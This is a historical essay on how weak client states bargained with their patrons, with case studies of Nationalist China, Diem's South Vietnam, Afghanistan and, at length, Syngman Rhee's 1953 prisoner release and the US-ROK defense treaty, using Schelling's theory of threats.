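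Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Moscow a reason to aid North Korea again. On 19 June 2024 Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, signed a treaty that commits Russia to help "with all means in its possession without delay" if another state invades North Korea. North Korea had already supplied munitions, and it later sent combat troops to Russia's Kursk region. *All the Way With Moscow?* (Lim and Lee, 2026) reports that an estimated 16,000 have stayed there to guard the border and clear mines. In August 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, warned that up to 50,000 more might come, but no large movement had been confirmed by late that month. *North Korea’s military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine* (Lee, 2026) describes North Korea as Russia's reserve arsenal and potentially its reserve army.

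Russia has sent oil, food and drone technology in return, and North Korea's economy grew 3.7 percent in 2024, its fastest rate in eight years. Moscow also blocks new United Nations sanctions. In July 2025 its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia understood the reasons for North Korea's nuclear program. Georgy Toloraya, a Russian specialist on Korea, later said that Moscow saw the transfer of satellite technology as "not completely prohibited", because North Korea had a legal right to explore space.

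Most of what Russia gives North Korea is payment for shells and soldiers, which Russia would have reason to buy even if no other power wanted North Korea as a client. Kim's ties with Russia may give him more leverage over China. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Xi Jinping stood with Kim on one side and Putin on the other, and Weathersby believes the Russian alliance has raised Kim's standing in Beijing. In July 2026 North Korea held high-level exchanges with China and Russia at once. The analysts in Anna J. Park's *North Korea courts China, Russia at once to build leverage against US* (2026) thought Washington was the real target of these exchanges.

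China has long been reluctant to punish North Korea. It joined in condemning the country's first five nuclear tests, but Radchenko argued in 2017 that it would not force Kim into submission for Washington, because doing so would not help China's claim to lead East Asia. China and Russia are also working together against the West, so each probably has less to fear from North Korea's friendship with the other than it did in 1960.

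Kim's value to Russia depends heavily on the war, because peace in Ukraine would leave Russia with much less use for North Korean shells and soldiers. He therefore needs Putin to believe that the two countries are becoming firm military allies. Experts quoted in Park Chan-kyong's *What does North Korea get from its blossoming ties with Russia?* (2026) say that Kim used his Russia Day message that June to reassure Putin of this. *The Russia-North Korea Partnership* (Abramson, 2026) argues that the relationship rests on self-interest and that this gives Ukraine and its allies a small opening.

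## Threatening to collapse: Nationalist China and South Vietnam

North Korea could turn from one communist power to the other, but a government fighting communist insurgents had no rival patron to turn to, because the Soviet Union and China usually sided with the insurgents. If the United States dreaded the government's defeat, however, the government's weakness gave Washington a reason to keep helping it and not to punish it.

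Suppose a patron would lose 100 if its client's government fell to the enemy, and the chance of that is 0.2 with aid and 0.7 without it. The patron threatens to stop the aid unless the client makes a reform. Carrying out the threat would raise the patron's expected loss from 20 to 70, so the client can refuse and expect the patron to back down. The client has this leverage only if the aid makes a large difference. If the government had a 0.65 chance of falling even with aid, cutting off the aid would raise the expected loss only from 65 to 70, and the patron might prefer to save its money.

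The patron's loss from the ruler's fall also depends on who would take over. If a general or an opposition leader had a 70 percent chance of holding the country, the patron's expected loss would be 30 instead of 100. A ruler who relies on the patron's fear of collapse therefore gains from having no plausible successor, and he can jail his rivals to help ensure there is none.

Some clients threaten collapse deliberately, for instance by hinting that they will stop fighting if the patron refuses them. A client that really is fragile can influence its patron without making a threat, even when its ruler insists that all is well. But a fragile government cannot offer to stop being weak in return for a concession, so the patron may make many concessions and still lose.

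Patrons usually ask such clients to strengthen themselves through reform. Ladwig (2009), in *Assisting Counterinsurgents*, explains that rulers resist because their first aim is usually to stay in power, and ending patronage, reforming the army or redistributing land can threaten them and their supporters as much as the insurgency does. For example, a single command and competent generals make an army more effective against rebels but also more capable of overthrowing the president.

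### Nationalist China, 1945-1949

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government and Mao Zedong's Communists raced to occupy the parts of China that Japan had held. The United States carried Nationalist troops to the northern cities and landed about 55,000 Marines. In December President Harry Truman sent General George Marshall, who had led the American army during the war, to arrange a ceasefire and a coalition government.

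Marshall told Chiang that continued American support required a settlement with the Communists, according to ChinaFile's *Mission Impossible*. But his instructions were to keep supporting the Nationalists if the talks failed. The historian Bevin Alexander argues in *Marshall, Apostle to the Chinese* that Chiang quickly saw how much power this gave him and never offered the Communists a substantial concession. The CIA's *George C Marshall Mission to China 1945 47* likewise concludes that Chiang had little reason to compromise or reform, because he knew Washington would back him in the end. Marshall arranged a ceasefire within weeks. In February 1946 the two sides agreed to reduce their armies to 50 government and 10 Communist divisions, but by the summer they were at war again.

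Washington then stopped arms exports to China but undercut its own embargo. Alexander notes in *The Chinese Defeat Marshall* that Washington sold the Nationalists surplus ships, air force supplies and vehicles as civilian goods, and that the Nationalists planned to resell much of this property to buy weapons. Washington partly lifted the embargo in October 1946 and ended it in May 1947. The embargo probably did little to limit Chiang's war. After it ended, his government signed only one contract for munitions on the American commercial market in the rest of 1947, although it held about $350 million in foreign exchange that June.

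Marshall expected China's economy to fail before the Nationalist army could defeat the Communists. *Notes on Meeting Between General Marshall and Generalissimo Chiang Kai-shek* (Marshall, 1946) records a three-hour conversation on 1 December in which he told Chiang that the military was taking about 90 percent of the budget and that a financial collapse would endanger the ruling party and help communism to spread. Chiang replied that China's economy was mostly agrarian and faced no such danger for about two years, and that he expected to destroy the Communist forces in eight to ten months. In this case the patron, not the client, warned of collapse. When Marshall told Chiang five weeks later that Truman had recalled him, Chiang asked about the things he hoped Marshall would do for China, such as reorganizing the army (Marshall, 1947, *General Marshall’s Notes on Meeting With Generalissimo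 Chiang Kai-shek at Nanking*).

Marshall became secretary of state that month. On 20 February 1948, he explained his China policy to a closed session of a congressional committee. The transcript is available as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Marshall Testimony of February 20, 1945* (1976), which has the wrong year in its title. He asked the members to keep his remarks secret because publicizing the Nationalist government's failures would damage its army's morale and encourage the Communists. Fear of a collapse thus made Washington reluctant even to criticize its client openly. Marshall also recalled that some of Chiang's associates had told him frankly that the United States would have to do what China needed, since the United States would probably soon be at war with the Soviet Union.

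By then the United States had authorized $1.432 billion in aid since Japan's surrender, at least half of it military, in addition to the surplus property. Accounts differ on how much of this helped Chiang's armies. III Publishing's *China and the United States of America*, drawing on a 1952 history, puts military lend-lease at $700 million, about half of which paid for moving troops. It adds that a $500 million credit from the Export-Import Bank, a government lender, never reached China. Utley's *The China Story*, which blames Washington for the Nationalists' defeat, puts postwar military aid at about $360 million. Chiang's government counted only $110 million as effective before 1948.

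Truman asked Congress on 18 February for another $570 million, according to the Truman Library (1948). In April, Congress passed the China Aid Act, which authorized $338 million in economic aid and a $125 million grant that Chiang could use for arms. Congress, where Chiang had determined supporters, exempted the grant from the conditions and controls on the economic aid, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

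Marshall supported economic aid but did not expect it to save the government. He told the committee that past actions and public sentiment already committed the United States to helping China, and that an abrupt refusal would have serious psychological effects there. But defeating the Communists would require Washington to pay for the Chinese war effort and economy, and practically take over the government. Washington did not have enough qualified people, Chinese nationalists would resent it, and withdrawing would be almost impossible. He also thought the loss would be bearable, because China lacked the raw materials and industry to become a first-class military power in the foreseeable future. The United States needed its strength for Western Europe, where he thought it had a good chance of stopping communism.

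Chiang's armies lost the decisive battles of the war over the following winter. In *Statement by Secretary of State Dean Acheson, August 5, 1949*, Acheson (1949) defended the decision not to rescue him. He argued that the only alternative was full-scale intervention for a government that had lost the confidence of its own troops and people, with American officers commanding Chinese armies and American forces probably joining the war. The Communists proclaimed the People's Republic that October, and Chiang moved his government to Taiwan in December.

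### What Diem promised in 1961

Ngo Dinh Diem had governed South Vietnam for more than six years when John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. The Viet Cong, communist insurgents supported by North Vietnam, were gaining ground. *The Kennedy Commitments and Programs, 1961* (2011) covers that year's bargaining and is part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Kennedy approved a plan that offered Diem $28.4 million to add 20,000 men to an army of 150,000, and $12.7 million for a rural Civil Guard. This was in addition to a $220 million aid program.

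In return, Washington asked Diem to bring opposition politicians into his cabinet, give the National Assembly some power, set up a central intelligence organization and simplify the army's chain of command. Forty-two officials, including 38 province chiefs, shared operational command of the army, and each answered directly to Diem. The Americans thought changing this was common sense. But paratroopers had tried to overthrow Diem a few months earlier, in November 1960, and a divided command made it harder for any one general to attempt another coup.

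The talks lasted from February to May. Washington held back the new aid while Diem stalled, but the American military grew impatient. In April the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba failed, and the American-backed side in neighboring Laos was close to defeat. Kennedy wanted to show that he would not retreat from Vietnam too, so he stopped pressing Diem and sent a new ambassador, Frederick Nolting, to win his confidence. Diem issued decrees on some of the reforms in mid-May, but they had no effect.

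Washington tried again in November, after Viet Cong attacks had shaken Saigon. It offered a much larger aid program, though not the ground troops that some of Kennedy's advisers wanted, and asked for reforms and a share in Diem's decisions. The reforms were so similar to those requested in January that the Pentagon historians thought the old list would have served equally well. They called the American bargaining position "feeble", largely because Washington could not contemplate another defeat in the region so soon after Laos. Kennedy settled for promises that fell well short of making aid conditional on reform.

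### The crisis of 1963

On 8 May 1963 government troops in the city of Hue fired on a Buddhist protest and killed nine people. The protests spread and became a focus for wider opposition to Diem, a Catholic. Nolting spent much of the summer urging concessions and left in August with vague assurances. Less than a week later, forces under Diem's brother and closest adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu, raided pagodas across the country and arrested more than 1,400 people. According to *The Overthrow of Ngo Dinh Diem, May-Nov, 1963* (2011), another Pentagon Papers volume, Nhu expected Washington to complain and then acquiesce, as it had so often before.

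The volume blames years of unreserved support for Diem, which it says "reversed the real power relationship between the two countries." Washington had ruled out several kinds of pressure in advance because it believed there was no alternative to him. Diem had made that belief more accurate by eliminating potential opponents.

On 24 August the State Department told the new ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, that Nhu had to go and that Diem might have to go too. American agents passed this on to South Vietnamese generals who were planning a coup, but by the end of the month the generals had called it off because they doubted that they had enough troops and feared that the Americans had leaked their plans.

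The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume IV, Vietnam, August-December 1963* contains minutes of the debate that followed. On 11 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that Diem and Nhu were capable of pulling "the temple down around their heads and ours" if they rejected American demands. The deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, reported that suspending any part of military aid would immediately halt the war effort, partly because the aid included ammunition and spare parts. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, asked whether anyone had estimated how Diem would react if told to comply or see the Americans leave, and nobody had. The minutes are good evidence that fear of collapse restrained Washington, though they also show how little officials had done to find out whether the fear was justified.

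The Americans also worried about Nhu's contacts with the North. A CIA paper in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum Prepared for the Director of Central Intelligence (McCone)* reports that he now acknowledged them and hinted that Saigon might consider an approach from Hanoi. One of his contacts was Mieczyslaw Maneli, the Polish member of the commission that supervised the 1954 ceasefire. According to the archive's summary of *Secret Telegram from Maneli (Saigon) to Spasowski (Warsaw)* (Maneli, 1963), Nhu said that he wanted a ceasefire but could make no concrete statement because of the United States. Two days later the CIA station reported Nhu's own version, published by the Wilson Center, in which he had told Maneli that exploring such a deal behind the Americans' back would be "immoral".

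Historians still disagree about what Nhu intended. Miller describes two theories, one that the brothers wanted only leverage over Washington and the other that they were angry enough with the Americans to make a separate peace. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought at the time that the threat might be a bluff and that Diem would probably stop short of a deal. But Rusk cited the possibility of a deal as a reason not to move against Diem too quickly, so the hints had some effect whether or not Nhu was serious.

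### The aid cuts and the coup

Kennedy eventually chose pressure that would hurt the regime before it hurt the war effort. The embassy had already suggested limiting any suspension to projects affecting Diem and his immediate supporters, according to the Office of the Historian's summary of its cable. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam*, dated 5 October, contains the final instructions. Washington withheld $20-25 million from a program that paid for commercial imports. It suspended loans of $10 million for Saigon's waterworks and $4 million for an electric power project. It also stopped supporting the special forces that had raided the pagodas, unless Diem put them under the army's general staff and sent them to fight.

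Lodge was to make no public announcement and set no deadline, so that Diem could respond without humiliation. Washington wanted him to release jailed students and Buddhists, end arbitrary arrests, keep combat troops in the field for 20 days out of 30 and reduce the role of Nhu and his wife. It estimated that it could keep up the pressure for only two to four months before the cuts began to substantially damage the war effort, so Diem needed to hold out only that long.

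Lodge avoided Diem and waited for him to ask for terms. They spent 27 October together, and Diem asked when the import program would resume. When Lodge asked what he would do in return, Diem changed the subject. On the morning of 1 November, Diem took Lodge aside and said he was ready to talk about what the United States wanted him to do. The generals attacked that afternoon. They captured Diem and Nhu the next day and had them killed.

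The cuts may therefore have begun to work after four weeks, but Diem had promised reforms before, and he died before anyone could test this promise. In August the generals had asked for a suspension of economic aid as a sign that Washington would support them, so they read the October suspension as permission to proceed, even though Kennedy's advisers had recommended against actively encouraging a coup. American agents had also told them that the United States would not "thwart" a coup. Diem had leverage as long as Washington believed that nobody else could hold South Vietnam together, and he lost it once enough officials there thought the generals could.

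### Why his successors were no easier to influence

The United States promised the generals that aid would resume immediately, and recognized their government on 8 November. The Pentagon historians concluded that helping to remove the previous government had made the United States more responsible for its successor and deepened its commitment. The new leaders had little reason to fear that Washington would soon abandon them.

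The generals who overthrew Diem were weaker than he had been. They had no organized political support, and Diem's habit of promoting officers for loyalty had left the army divided. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had warned Kennedy that one coup would lead to others, and in January 1964 General Nguyen Khanh overthrew the new leaders. With Diem's reporting system gone, the Americans discovered that the war was going worse than they had believed. A government closer to collapse was even harder to punish, and Washington had to persuade new people each time the leadership changed.

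The generals may have killed Diem and Nhu so that Washington would have no rival to back. An Asia Times article on newly released records mentions a document suggesting they feared that Washington would otherwise change its mind and put the brothers back in power.

Washington's only remaining threat was to leave. In October 1963 it announced that it would withdraw 1,000 advisers by the end of the year and expected to finish most of its military task by the end of 1965. *Pentagon Papers Part IV B 4* concludes that the plan may have frightened Saigon but did not induce Diem or his successors to reform or make the army fight harder. Robert Kennedy had raised disengagement in September 1963, but the administration never seriously considered it. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent combat troops to the South.

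### Why Chiang fell and Saigon got more help

American officials expected to lose less from a collapse in China than from one in South Vietnam. Marshall concluded that China mattered less than Western Europe. South Vietnam was much smaller than China and had even less industry, but by 1961 Washington believed that its fall would endanger the rest of Southeast Asia and damage confidence in American promises. The loss of China had contributed to this belief and made Washington willing to do more to prevent another client's collapse. At the September 1963 meeting, Rusk recalled that the United States had ended its support for Chiang and Mao had taken over, and he argued against making the same mistake with Diem.

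The two governments also differed in how much help they seemed to need. Marshall thought aid in any amount was unlikely to restore Chiang's control over all of China unless Chiang reached a political agreement with his opponents, so withholding it would not greatly change the outcome. In South Vietnam, each new American commitment looked manageable and seemed to have a fair chance of success. Kennedy's first offer was about $41 million, and nobody asked him at the outset to decide whether South Vietnam was worth the half a million American soldiers who were there by 1968.

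Chiang's fall also shows that a client does not gain much from being irreplaceable if the patron can tolerate its defeat. Washington had no other anticommunist government to support in China, and it still let him lose. In Saigon, it replaced Diem because it thought it had found better rulers. But it had no substitute for the South Vietnamese state, which kept its leverage after Diem had lost his. That leverage was not permanent. American troops left in 1973, Congress reduced aid the following year, and the United States let South Vietnam fall in 1975.

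### Afghanistan

The United States spent about $145 billion on rebuilding Afghanistan between 2002 and 2021, according to *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited the effort. SIGAR's earlier report *Corruption in Conflict* (2016) describes a problem like the one Lodge faced. American officials knew that corruption was weakening the Afghan government, but they repeatedly put security and political stability first. When Afghan investigators arrested an aide to President Hamid Karzai in 2010 on evidence of bribery, Karzai had him released the same day.

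Washington then changed its estimate of what it would lose if the Afghan government collapsed. In February 2020 it signed an agreement with the Taliban, the insurgents it had been fighting since 2001, without the Afghan government's participation. Washington promised to withdraw its forces, and the Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or other groups use Afghanistan to threaten the United States. If the Taliban could be trusted to keep that promise, Washington no longer needed the Afghan government to achieve its main purpose in the country. President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

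SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) lists the government's failure to recognize that the United States really intended to leave as one cause of the collapse. In another inquiry, SIGAR found that the withdrawal of American troops and contractors was the single most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces, which had relied on American air support and on contractors to maintain their aircraft. Their dependence was real, but it no longer persuaded Washington to stay.

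## Threatening to wreck the patron's policy: Syngman Rhee and the Korean armistice

Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, was better placed in 1953 than the Afghan government, which could not stop the Americans from leaving. He bitterly opposed the armistice that the United States and its allies were negotiating with China and North Korea. His troops held part of the front line and guarded thousands of the prisoners whose future was the last major issue in the talks. Even if Washington signed an armistice without him, it could not be sure that the armistice would hold.

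A client in this position can make a spoiling threat, in which it threatens to ruin something its patron wants and offers to hold back in return for concessions. The client needs only a way to interfere that the patron cannot easily block; it does not have to change sides or collapse. Suppose an armistice is worth 100 to the patron, and the client has a 0.4 chance of wrecking it. A reliable promise of restraint is then worth up to 40. The patron would accept a loss of 25 from giving the client a defense treaty. It would not accept a loss of 300 from fighting a new war, even if the client were otherwise certain to wreck the armistice. A client can therefore use a spoiling threat to win large concessions on other matters without changing the policy it objects to.

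### Making a self-destructive threat believable

South Korea depended on American supplies, so Rhee would have badly harmed his own country by fighting on alone. The economist Schelling (1980) examined threats of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Once such a threat has failed, the person who made it has no incentive to carry it out, so the other side has reason to ignore it. Schelling suggested that the threatener can pretend that the damage to himself would be small, or that he mistakenly believes it would be. He can also pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept the damage, although Schelling thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful." A reputation for rashness helps a client in the same way, because its patron can no longer assume that the client will stop when its own interests require it.

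A leader can also give up his freedom to back down. Schelling's example is a union official who stirs up the members before a wage negotiation until he would lose his post if he accepted less than he had promised them. Governments do the same when they arouse public opinion against any concession. A negotiator who does this may get stuck in a position the other side cannot accept.

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes another of Schelling's ideas, the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall by accident, and the other may give in to end the risk. A client can create a similar risk by provoking the enemy or its patron's troops, because the fighting might spread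 even if nobody wanted it to. Schelling's climber takes the risk deliberately, but *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article in *International Security*, points out that emotions can also introduce chance into bargaining, in ways that a theory of rational leaders does not predict.

### What Rhee asked for

In late March 1953 the Communists signaled that they would compromise over prisoners of war. Rhee wanted to fight on until Korea was unified, and he feared that the Americans would leave his country to face another invasion. Korean War Online's *Leader of the Opposition*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes the campaign that followed. On 6 April 50,000 people rallied against the armistice in Seoul, and four days later 50,000 students marched through Pusan with posters reading "Unification or Death". On 24 April Rhee's ambassador told Washington that if an armistice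 let Chinese troops stay in Korea, Rhee was preparing to withdraw his army from the UN Command, the American-led force that controlled it.

General Mark Clark, who led the UN Command, saw Rhee three days later and thought he was bluffing. On 30 April Rhee set out the conditions on which UN troops could leave Korea, which included a defense pact with the United States and a larger South Korean army. By mid-May Clark believed that Rhee knew the armistice would go ahead and was bargaining for the pact, more economic aid and the appearance of a voice in the talks.

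Washington did not offer the pact. On 25 May the UN negotiators presented their final terms, which dropped an earlier demand to free the Korean prisoners who refused to go home. A neutral commission would take custody of them, and Indian troops would guard them while Communist representatives tried to persuade them to return. Clark and the American ambassador, Ellis Briggs, told Rhee about these terms only as the other side was receiving them. They offered him military and economic support if he cooperated, but said a treaty was impossible for now.

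Clark reported in *The Commander in Chief, United Nations Command (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs* that Rhee said he was not agitating against an armistice and that Koreans would not accept the new terms "even if the government tells them to do so." This closely resembles the argument of Schelling's union official. The Americans had some reason to doubt Rhee's claim, since one of their generals had reported in April that he seemed able to steer public opinion however he liked. Rhee also told Clark that the United States could withdraw all its troops and aid. He denied that this was a threat or blackmail and added, "We will die, we will go alone, one way or the other."

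### The choice on 29 May

Clark then sent Washington a list of what Rhee could do. General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, read it to officials from the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 29 May, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*. Rhee could free the North Korean prisoners, offer the enemy a separate armistice, pull his delegates out of the talks or take his army out of the UN Command. He could also stir up riots against the foreign personnel who would supervise the armistice, send guerrillas against the Communists, or call strikes among the Korean workers the UN forces relied on.

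Clark thought a South Korean ground offensive would run out of supplies in about three days. He worried more about smaller acts. For example, he saw no feasible response if South Korean troops refused to leave the demilitarized zone after an armistice. Washington could stop an offensive by withholding fuel and ammunition, but Rhee could release prisoners or call a labor strike without either.

The meeting considered three responses: promising Rhee a pact, removing him from power, or withdrawing from Korea. The Army already had a plan for removing him, called Everready. Taylor (1953) had drafted an outline of it on 4 May in *Paper Submitted by the Commanding General of the United States Eighth Army*. The outline covered cases in which South Korean forces stopped responding to orders, acted independently, or became openly hostile. Possible measures began with talking to the commanders of disaffected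 units and escalated to cutting off supplies and, as a last resort, arresting "dissident military and civil leaders" and proclaiming a military government in the name of the United Nations.

Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, asked whether taking over the Korean government would make the Americans the aggressors, and whether they could pull out instead. Collins replied that withdrawing would be very difficult if the Communists attacked at the same time. He preferred to take Rhee into custody rather than agree to a pact, which he said would be "an open admission on our part that Rhee has the whip hand."

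Admiral Duncan thought the pact might be worth giving, because an uncontrolled Rhee could expose the UN forces to a disastrous defeat. Johnson, a State Department official, saw that Washington only had to promise to negotiate one and could then keep using the unfinished treaty to put pressure on Rhee. President Eisenhower had decided against a pact the week before, but Johnson doubted that the president had fully appreciated how much trouble the South Koreans could cause.

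The next day Eisenhower approved an offer to Rhee. In *The Chief of Staff United States Army (Collins) to the Commander*, Collins (1953) told Clark that in return Rhee would have to stop agitating against the armistice, cooperate in carrying it out and leave his army under Clark's operational control. In a separate message, Collins refused Clark permission to set up a military government but still allowed him to take steps to protect his own forces.

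### An offer held back

Clark and Briggs did not offer Rhee a pact at once. Clark (1953), in *The Commander in Chief Far East (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*, predicted that Rhee would not take serious action without warning, because "he will threaten before he acts." Briggs (1953), in *The Ambassador in Korea (Briggs) to the Department of State*, was more pessimistic. He thought that a pact might have reconciled Rhee to the armistice if Washington had offered it earlier and consulted Rhee about the terms, but that a late offer might look like piecemeal bargaining and encourage him to ask for more.

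Eisenhower wrote to Rhee on 6 June that the United States was prepared to make a mutual security treaty. That day, in *Statement by President Syngman Rhee*, Rhee (1953) publicly demanded a pact that would make American help "automatic and instantaneous" if anyone attacked Korea. Otherwise, he wrote, the Americans must allow his country to fight on. On 17 June he told Briggs that he could not accept a treaty if he had to consent to the armistice in return.

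Rhee had already been preparing to release the Korean prisoners. On 12 May he asked Clark whether the South Korean guards could free them without Clark's involvement, and Clark reminded him that the guards were under the UN Command. In late May Clark warned Washington that Rhee might release the prisoners and that the UN Command could do little about it. If Clark replaced the guards with Americans, they might have to use force against men who only wanted to avoid returning to Communist rule. In early June Rhee put a trusted general, Won Yong Duk, in charge of the military police, under a chain of command that ran to the defense minister and bypassed the UN Command.

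### The release of the prisoners

Between midnight and dawn on 18 June, about 25,000 North Korean prisoners left four camps with the guards' help. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, staff officers from both sides had just agreed on every paragraph of the armistice. Rhee later told Clark that he had given no warning because it "would have embarrassed you."

Accounts of the release give figures from 25,000 to 27,000 because the escapes went on for days. The lower figure comes from the UN Command's announcement on 18 June. Hundreds more prisoners broke out after American troops had taken over the camps. The number of Koreans held there who refused to go home fell from about 35,400 on 17 June to 8,600 at the end of the month, a drop of 26,800 that includes 61 men who died trying to escape.

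Eisenhower saw that he would have to disown the release or take responsibility for it. In the University of Maryland's *Minutes of Discussion at the 150th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he warned that people could take the release as proof that the United States could not even control South Korea. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* for 19 June shows how little officials now trusted their own judgment of Rhee. The night before the escape, the American camp commanders had reported that their Korean guards would obey orders. Duncan argued that the only way to find out whether Rhee was bluffing was to sign the armistice and see what he did.

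Robert Bowie of the State Department thought the Americans had no room to maneuver unless they were prepared to leave Korea. General John Hull of the Army said they had to give in to Rhee, get out or "break him". But congressional leaders would not accept deposing Rhee or fighting South Korean troops, and Eisenhower was unwilling to withdraw. Rhee's release of prisoners had made his other threats more believable, and Washington had ruled out the responses most likely to frighten him.

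### The Robertson mission

Robertson went to Seoul to negotiate. Washington had proposed the trip before the release, and Rhee had welcomed it on 17 June, but the release gave Rhee more leverage. On 22 June he gave Clark a draft of his terms. The peace conference that was to follow the armistice could last no more than 90 days. If it failed to unify Korea and secure the withdrawal of Chinese forces, the armistice would lapse and South Korean forces would advance north with American air and naval support. He also wanted the defense pact before the armistice, enough aid to rebuild his army and economy, and a ban on foreign guards and Communist representatives entering South Korea to deal with prisoners. In return he would leave his army in the UN Command. His troops would carry out the armistice on their commanders' orders, without his government accepting it.

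Robertson (1953), in *The Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)*, found Rhee far more flexible in private than in front of his ministers. On 26 June Rhee indicated that he would accept the truce with four changes, none of which committed the United States to resume the war. Robertson and Clark put the American offers in writing the next day, but Rhee then raised his demands again. Dulles (1953), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, reported that Rhee wanted both countries to return to war immediately if the conference had not unified Korea within 90 days. Dulles agreed with the two envoys that they could not put enough pressure on Rhee while their instructions ruled out a withdrawal.

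Washington had told Clark that he could let the South Koreans think the UN forces were leaving, so he bluffed too. By 5 July he had moved troops, slowed supplies and suspended shipments of equipment for four new South Korean divisions. On 8 July the Communist side agreed to resume the talks, so the release had not ended them. By 12 July Robertson had a letter from Rhee promising not to obstruct the armistice. The two sides signed it on 27 July, without South Korea. A meeting record published by the Wilson Center (1953) shows that Clark tried that day to persuade Rhee to attend the signing, partly by assuring him that Kim Il Sung would not be there.

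### What the release added

Most of what Rhee received in July had been on offer before he freed the prisoners.

| Issue | Washington's position before 18 June | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defense treaty | Offered on 6 June if Rhee cooperated | Promised for after the armistice |
| Army of 20 divisions | Approved on 14 May, later tied to cooperation | Promised again |
| Economic aid | Promised in general terms | Long-term aid, starting with $200 million |
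| Peace conference | No time limit | Both countries would leave after 90 days without progress |
| Koreans who refused to go home | A neutral commission would hold them, with Indian guards | Almost 27,000 left the camps; the rest would go to the demilitarized zone, and no Indian troops would land in South Korea |
| War to unify Korea | Refused | Refused |

The release freed the prisoners, as Rhee wanted, and probably helped him with the time limit and the Indian guards. It may also have reduced what he had to concede in return for the treaty. On 30 May Washington wanted him to end his opposition to the armistice and cooperate in carrying it out, but in July it settled for a promise not to obstruct it. The release also left the United States fighting for more than five weeks after the two sides had agreed on the text.

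The Army history on Korean War Online concludes that Rhee could have won everything through ordinary diplomacy and that his campaign only made it harder for the Americans to yield gracefully. This is plausible for the prisoner release, but less so for the earlier threats. Washington was still refusing the treaty on 25 May. It changed its position within five days, after Clark described the damage Rhee could do, and the discussion on 29 May was almost entirely about preventing that damage. The chapter heading in the Office of the Historian's *Communist and UNC Proposals at Panmunjom* likewise presents the treaty as the alternative to Everready. Clark already favored a treaty, so Rhee might have got one eventually, but the threats brought the offer forward.

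*The Influence of Small States upon the Superpowers*, the 1975 article that ranked five South Korean techniques, is more skeptical of threats. It rates moral suasion as effective, along with public calls for assistance and for cooperation against the common enemy. It ranks refusing to cooperate and making policy proposals for bargaining advantage lowest.

The disagreement is partly about what Rhee was trying to achieve. The study treats the release mainly as an attempt to break up the talks and bring about a military victory, and by that standard it failed. If he also wanted a treaty and aid, his refusal to cooperate looks more successful. The five techniques are also hard to separate. Robertson spent two weeks listening to Rhee's moral case, but he might not have stayed so long if Rhee had been unable to cause more trouble. But appeals to a common cause had helped bring American troops to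 Korea, and their arrival was worth more to Rhee than anything he gained in 1953.

### What Washington refused

In August Dulles went to Seoul to settle the treaty. The Wilson Center's *Summary Memorandum, US-ROK Mutual Defense Treaty (August 6)* (1953) mentions twelve requests from Rhee, including one for support in resuming the war. Rhee also pleaded for a clause that would make American military action automatic. According to Robertson, the American draft passed with only minor changes. The *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (Young)* (1953) explains that Dulles had already ruled out the NATO formula because it gave the president extra powers to treat an attack on an ally like an attack on the United States. The treaty, signed on 1 October, left each country to act through its own constitutional processes.

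Rhee could still threaten to attack the North. The Office of the Historian's *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea*, a National Security Council paper written after the armistice, examined how the United States might respond. American troops could hold their positions and deny him supplies, but a Communist counterattack might cut them off. Withdrawing would take at least six months and would eventually lose all of Korea. Joining the attack would allow Rhee "to exercise the powers of deciding on war or peace for the United States." The planners believed he might attack if he saw even a slight chance of dragging the Americans in, but would not if he was convinced they would stay out. His threat depended on the kind of risk Schelling described, because he needed only a fair chance that the fighting would draw Washington in, not a promise of its support.

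The United States kept refusing to back a march north, but it had to keep paying Rhee not to start one. Rhee had promised to leave his army under the UN Command only until the treaty took effect. When the peace conference in Geneva failed in June 1954, Briggs feared that Rhee would feel free to act alone. Dulles invited Rhee to Washington, and the two governments negotiated until 17 November, when the treaty came into force alongside an agreement on aid and command.

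Yungblud and Sadakov (2021), in *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter*, argue that South Korea joined the American security system on American terms. Washington conceded the treaty and the aid, but it secured control of the South Korean forces, gave its aid coordinator broad authority and kept substantial forces of its own in the country. The political scientist Victor Cha goes further, arguing that Washington meant the treaty itself to control Rhee. The documents support the view that the command arrangements were meant to control him, as these were a condition of the American offer from 30 May 1953 onward. The documents fit less well with the idea that Washington planned the alliance as a restraint from the start, since Eisenhower refused a pact until Rhee looked capable of wrecking the armistice.

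## East Germany, the Berlin Wall and the claim that junior allies drove the Cold War

Rhee could threaten the armistice because his own soldiers guarded the prisoners. Walter Ulbricht, the Communist leader of East Germany, was in a weaker position because Soviet troops occupied his country and their tanks had saved his government from a popular uprising in June 1953. But the historian Hope Harrison (1993), in *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'*, argues that Ulbricht pushed a reluctant Nikita Khrushchev into building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. She was one of the first Americans to study these events in the archives of Moscow and East Berlin, and her findings became part of a wider argument that junior allies drove much of the Cold War.

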